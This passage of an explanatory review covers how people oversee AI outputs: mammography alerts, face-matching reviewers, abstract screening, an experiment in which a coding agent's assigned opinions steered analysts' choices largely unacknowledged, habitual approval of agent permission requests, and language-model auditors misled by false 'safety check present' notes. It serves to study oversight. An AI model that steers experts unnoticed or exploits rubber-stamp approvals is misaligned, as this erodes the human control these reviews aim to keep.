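Germany's screening programme used a different design, which shows more directly how radiologists respond to alerts. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled clearly harmless examinations "normal". It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only when a radiologist judged an image harmless but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

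The software showed this alert in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, or 48%, and 204 of those women had cancer. At least 9% of all the alerts were therefore right, about the same precision as in the first section's queue. After an alert was accepted, more radiologists discussed the case before any treatment, so about four needless acceptances for every cancer found seems reasonable. The study did not measure cancers that were diagnosed later, so nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

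The "normal" labels provide a rough test of omission errors. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this label. In the control group, where radiologists could not see the labels, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the label may have led them to overlook about 16 cancers.

Other explanations are at least as likely. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so the two sets of images may have differed, and the difference in results is only borderline statistically significant. Radiologists also recalled 12.3 women per 1,000 from the "normal" examinations with AI and 10.8 without it, so they had not stopped looking for problems. They read images labelled "normal" faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for unlabelled images, but harmless images may be quicker to read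 anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI.

In the study's statistical model, the overall cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because radiologists chose when to use AI. But the German sites used machines from five manufacturers, so the benefit is less likely to depend on one set of equipment.

### Faces and the reviewer's own ability

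Radiologists in both studies had trained for years to read mammograms, but an institution that uses facial recognition may give the final decision to someone with no particular talent for recognising faces. David Dobolyi and colleagues compared human judgements of facial similarity with those of six facial-recognition systems and gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), people with high scores were much more likely to agree with the algorithms about similarity.

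This makes differences between reviewers important, but it doesn't show that the best recognisers are best at catching wrong matches. A more accurate reviewer tends to agree more with an accurate machine, but she can correct its mistakes only if she doesn't make the same ones (see the section on feedback).

People who are good at recognising faces may well share the software's mistakes that matter most. Software that searches millions of faces returns the one most like the suspect's, so a wrong match is likely to look convincing to a person too. To find out, researchers would have to test people of different ability on the algorithm's false matches.

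Agreement between people and algorithms also sometimes differed between pairs of Black faces and pairs of white faces, and the pattern varied by system. A reviewer who has learned where one system tends to fail may therefore have to learn this again when the institution buys another.

### Screening abstracts and supervising grades

Researchers reviewing the literature often start with thousands of abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and decide which papers to read in full. This task resembles working through an alert queue, and AI systems now do part of the sorting. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which 977 people screened abstracts. They were randomly assigned to see AI recommendations to include an abstract, AI disapprovals, or no AI input. Each person saw some abstracts from prestigious journals, some from less prestigious ones, and some with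 no journal named.

The AI's appraisals consistently swayed decisions among Western graduate students, Asian graduates and Western professionals. A journal's prestige had little effect, except that people more often included irrelevant abstracts from prestigious journals. The comparison with a group that had no AI makes these findings good evidence that AI appraisals influence people who screen text.

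Some of that influence is reasonable, because an AI's appraisal normally carries information about whether an abstract is relevant, while a journal's prestige carries almost none.

Graders in another experiment resisted recommendations more when told they came from an AI. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes a preregistered study in PNAS Nexus by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, who asked education experts to grade student work after seeing a recommended grade. The recommendations were identical, but the researchers told some experts that they came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader. When the recommended grade was lower than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they thought it came from an AI, and the gap between the recommended and final grades was 22% larger than with the human label.

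The two results are compatible because people can give an AI's opinion a lot of weight, compared with receiving no opinion, and still give it less weight than a colleague's. The grading result also agrees with the experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. The grading result doesn't show that the graders relied on the AI too little, because a harsh grade may well have needed correcting.

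### Fifty analysts and an agent with an assigned opinion

An alert includes at most a short message, but many people now work with *AI agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that the expert still makes the important decisions in such work.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how well an advisory programme for farmers had worked. They had to make four choices along the way and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. Turner (2026) lists the choices in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One was whether to measure a farm's success by crop yield per hectare or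 by yield relative to operating costs. Another was whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent argued honestly for that option but was instructed to switch if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across the four intermediate decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have chosen it about half the time even if the agent had had no influence. A better measure of its influence is how much more often they chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one. That difference was 72 percentage points. Unless some analysts deliberately chose against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions.

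The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, its four earlier opinions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can influence an expert's conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even if the expert decides the last step independently.

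Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments. An institution that asks reviewers to explain their decisions might therefore mistake the machine's arguments for independent judgement.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. But when they did have one and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The study had only one task, with synthetic data from a field new to the participants, nearly a third of whom had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

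### Why a judgement call is different from an alert

The 86% comes from decisions in which both options were acceptable, so it is not a rate of following wrong alerts. A reviewer who checks the evidence may discover that an alert on a genuine payment is wrong, but these analysts could have checked everything the agent told them and found no mistake. As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, the usual definition of overreliance requires a right answer, so it doesn't apply here. Deferring could be sensible, since it saves time and doesn't lead to a worse choice on any single decision.

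The harm appears when many people use the same agent. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) notes that independent research teams regularly reach conflicting conclusions from the same data, which is a useful warning that the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. KIberblick reports that when the researchers assigned the agent no opinion, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If every analyst follows it, their results will agree, and readers may mistake the agreement for strong evidence. This uniformity isn't inevitable, since Bertran and colleagues obtained a wide range of conclusions from AI analysts working on their own.

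Some alerts are partly judgement calls, such as a flag on a post that might be either harassment or a joke between friends. Seeded test items work poorly for such cases because nobody can say what the correct answer is. The analyst trial suggests another way to measure the machine's influence. A team could randomly hide its recommendation on some posts and compare reviewers' decisions on those posts with their decisions on the rest. The difference would show how much reviewers follow the machine, but not whether they are right to follow it.

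### Permission requests from coding agents

Many coding agents ask a person's permission before they run a command, delete a file or connect to the internet. Each request is a kind of alert, but the type of action usually triggers it, rather than evidence that something is wrong. Most requests are therefore harmless, much like the benign triggers that fill the queues in security operations centres.

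An approval rate is a poor measure of review quality, as are the agreement and override rates discussed earlier. If one request in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses exactly the harmful ones has an approval rate of 99.8%, barely below the 100% of a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

These conditions encourage people to approve requests by habit. Refusing a request interrupts work the person wants done, while approving it takes one click. At 30 seconds each, reading 200 requests properly would take 100 minutes, a large part of the time the agent was supposed to save. Some commands are hard to check, such as one that downloads a program and runs it. The agent may add a plausible explanation, and experiments with written explanations suggest this would make people more willing to approve both harmless and harmful requests.

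Seeded test items would be a better measure. A company could occasionally insert disabled harmful commands and unusual but harmless ones, then count how many of each kind reviewers refused.

### Fraud review and content moderation

Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports concern among bank leaders that bored employees will miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. This is a concern, not a measured effect.

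None of the experiments above tested working fraud analysts or content moderators, so the evidence for these two jobs has to come from similar tasks. The abstract-screening experiments are probably the closest to moderation, because people applied criteria to short texts and saw an AI's opinion. Experiments with fake hotel reviews also resemble moderation, but they used lay people with no workplace rules or backlog.

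For fraud, the closest field evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Call screeners there often overrode faulty risk scores, helped by records with information the scores didn't reflect. A fraud analyst who can see a customer's full history and call the customer may also be able to catch faulty scores, but one who sees only the payment and a score has little basis for overriding it.

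Neither comparison covers deliberate evasion. Families reported to a hotline don't change their behaviour to get a low score, but fraudsters test which payments get through and adjust their methods. The cases the machine misses will therefore tend to be ones that people also find hard to recognise.

### When the reviewer is a language model

Some institutions now give the alerts to a language model before, or instead of, a person. *Trusting the Tool* tested how well such models check the output of a static analyser, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits of functions that either contained a known vulnerability or had been repaired. The researchers added notes from the analyser, some true and some false. A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm stated that an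 existing check was missing.

False assurances lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, and the difference held in a repeat with seven new models.

A likely reason is that an alarm gives the model something to look for. Given a note that a check is missing, the model searches for the check, finds it and rejects the note. It has less reason to search when the note is that the check is present. Students in the simulated cockpit likewise had no cue to investigate when their aid gave no alert, though an explicit assurance is stronger than silence.

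Giving the model more information did not reliably improve its judgments. In a preliminary study of 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, one model judged 10 pairs correctly without the analyser's notes and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 pairs correctly, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help either. The most promising instruction failed when the researchers tried it on new code. A separate step worked better: the researchers had the model check each note against the code on its own, then showed it which notes had failed before it gave a verdict. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

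A reviewer should be wary when an analyser and a language model agree. If both report that a function is safe, but the model accepted the analyser's result without checking it, the model's report adds no evidence, and both may be wrong.

### Sorting the earlier findings

The evidence that a finding carries over to AI screening is strongest when researchers tested people with a current AI system or with advice designed to look like its output. A second group of findings plausibly carries over because the tasks are similar. A third group comes from older or simpler settings that differ from AI screening in ways likely to matter.

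| Earlier finding | Evidence for AI screening | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| People follow some wrong advice that they could have rejected | Physicians with language-model advice, radiologists with AI ratings | Direct |
| An imperfect machine can improve the overall result | Swedish trial, German study | Direct |
| Written reasons make advice more persuasive, right or wrong | Lay people judging skin images | Direct |
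| People don't always defer more to machines than to people | Graders, physicians | Direct |
| Reviewers respond less as false alarms and repeats multiply | Drug alerts, interviews with security analysts | Plausible |
| People miss more problems when problems are rare | Visual search, including mammograms | Plausible for text and code |
| Reviewers without feedback fail to notice a machine's decline | Doctors and students with a failing AI | Plausible for other tasks |
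| Judging first reduces overreliance | Part of two successful mammography workflows, mixed results in experiments | Plausible in some tasks |
| Aids stop helping below about 70% accuracy | Simple laboratory tasks | Untested |
| A short briefing reduces commission errors | Students in a simulated cockpit | Untested |
| Scores on planted items predict real performance | Baggage screening | Untested |

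How much of the low-prevalence effect carries over probably depends on the task. The effect is well established for people who search images, and part of it comes from stopping the search too soon. That part should disappear when a moderator reads a two-line post, because there is nothing to search. The tendency to demand more evidence before reporting a problem should remain, because it depends on how often the person expects one. A programmer who reviews thousands of lines of code does have to search, so both parts may apply.

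The 70% rule carries over least well to language models. Researchers derived it from aids that gave simple signals while people could see all the raw data. A language model can give fluent arguments for its mistakes, so it might need to be more than 70% accurate to help. But it can also point to the exact sentence or line of code that settles the question, so a model with accuracy well below 70% could still help a reviewer, as long as each check takes only a few seconds.
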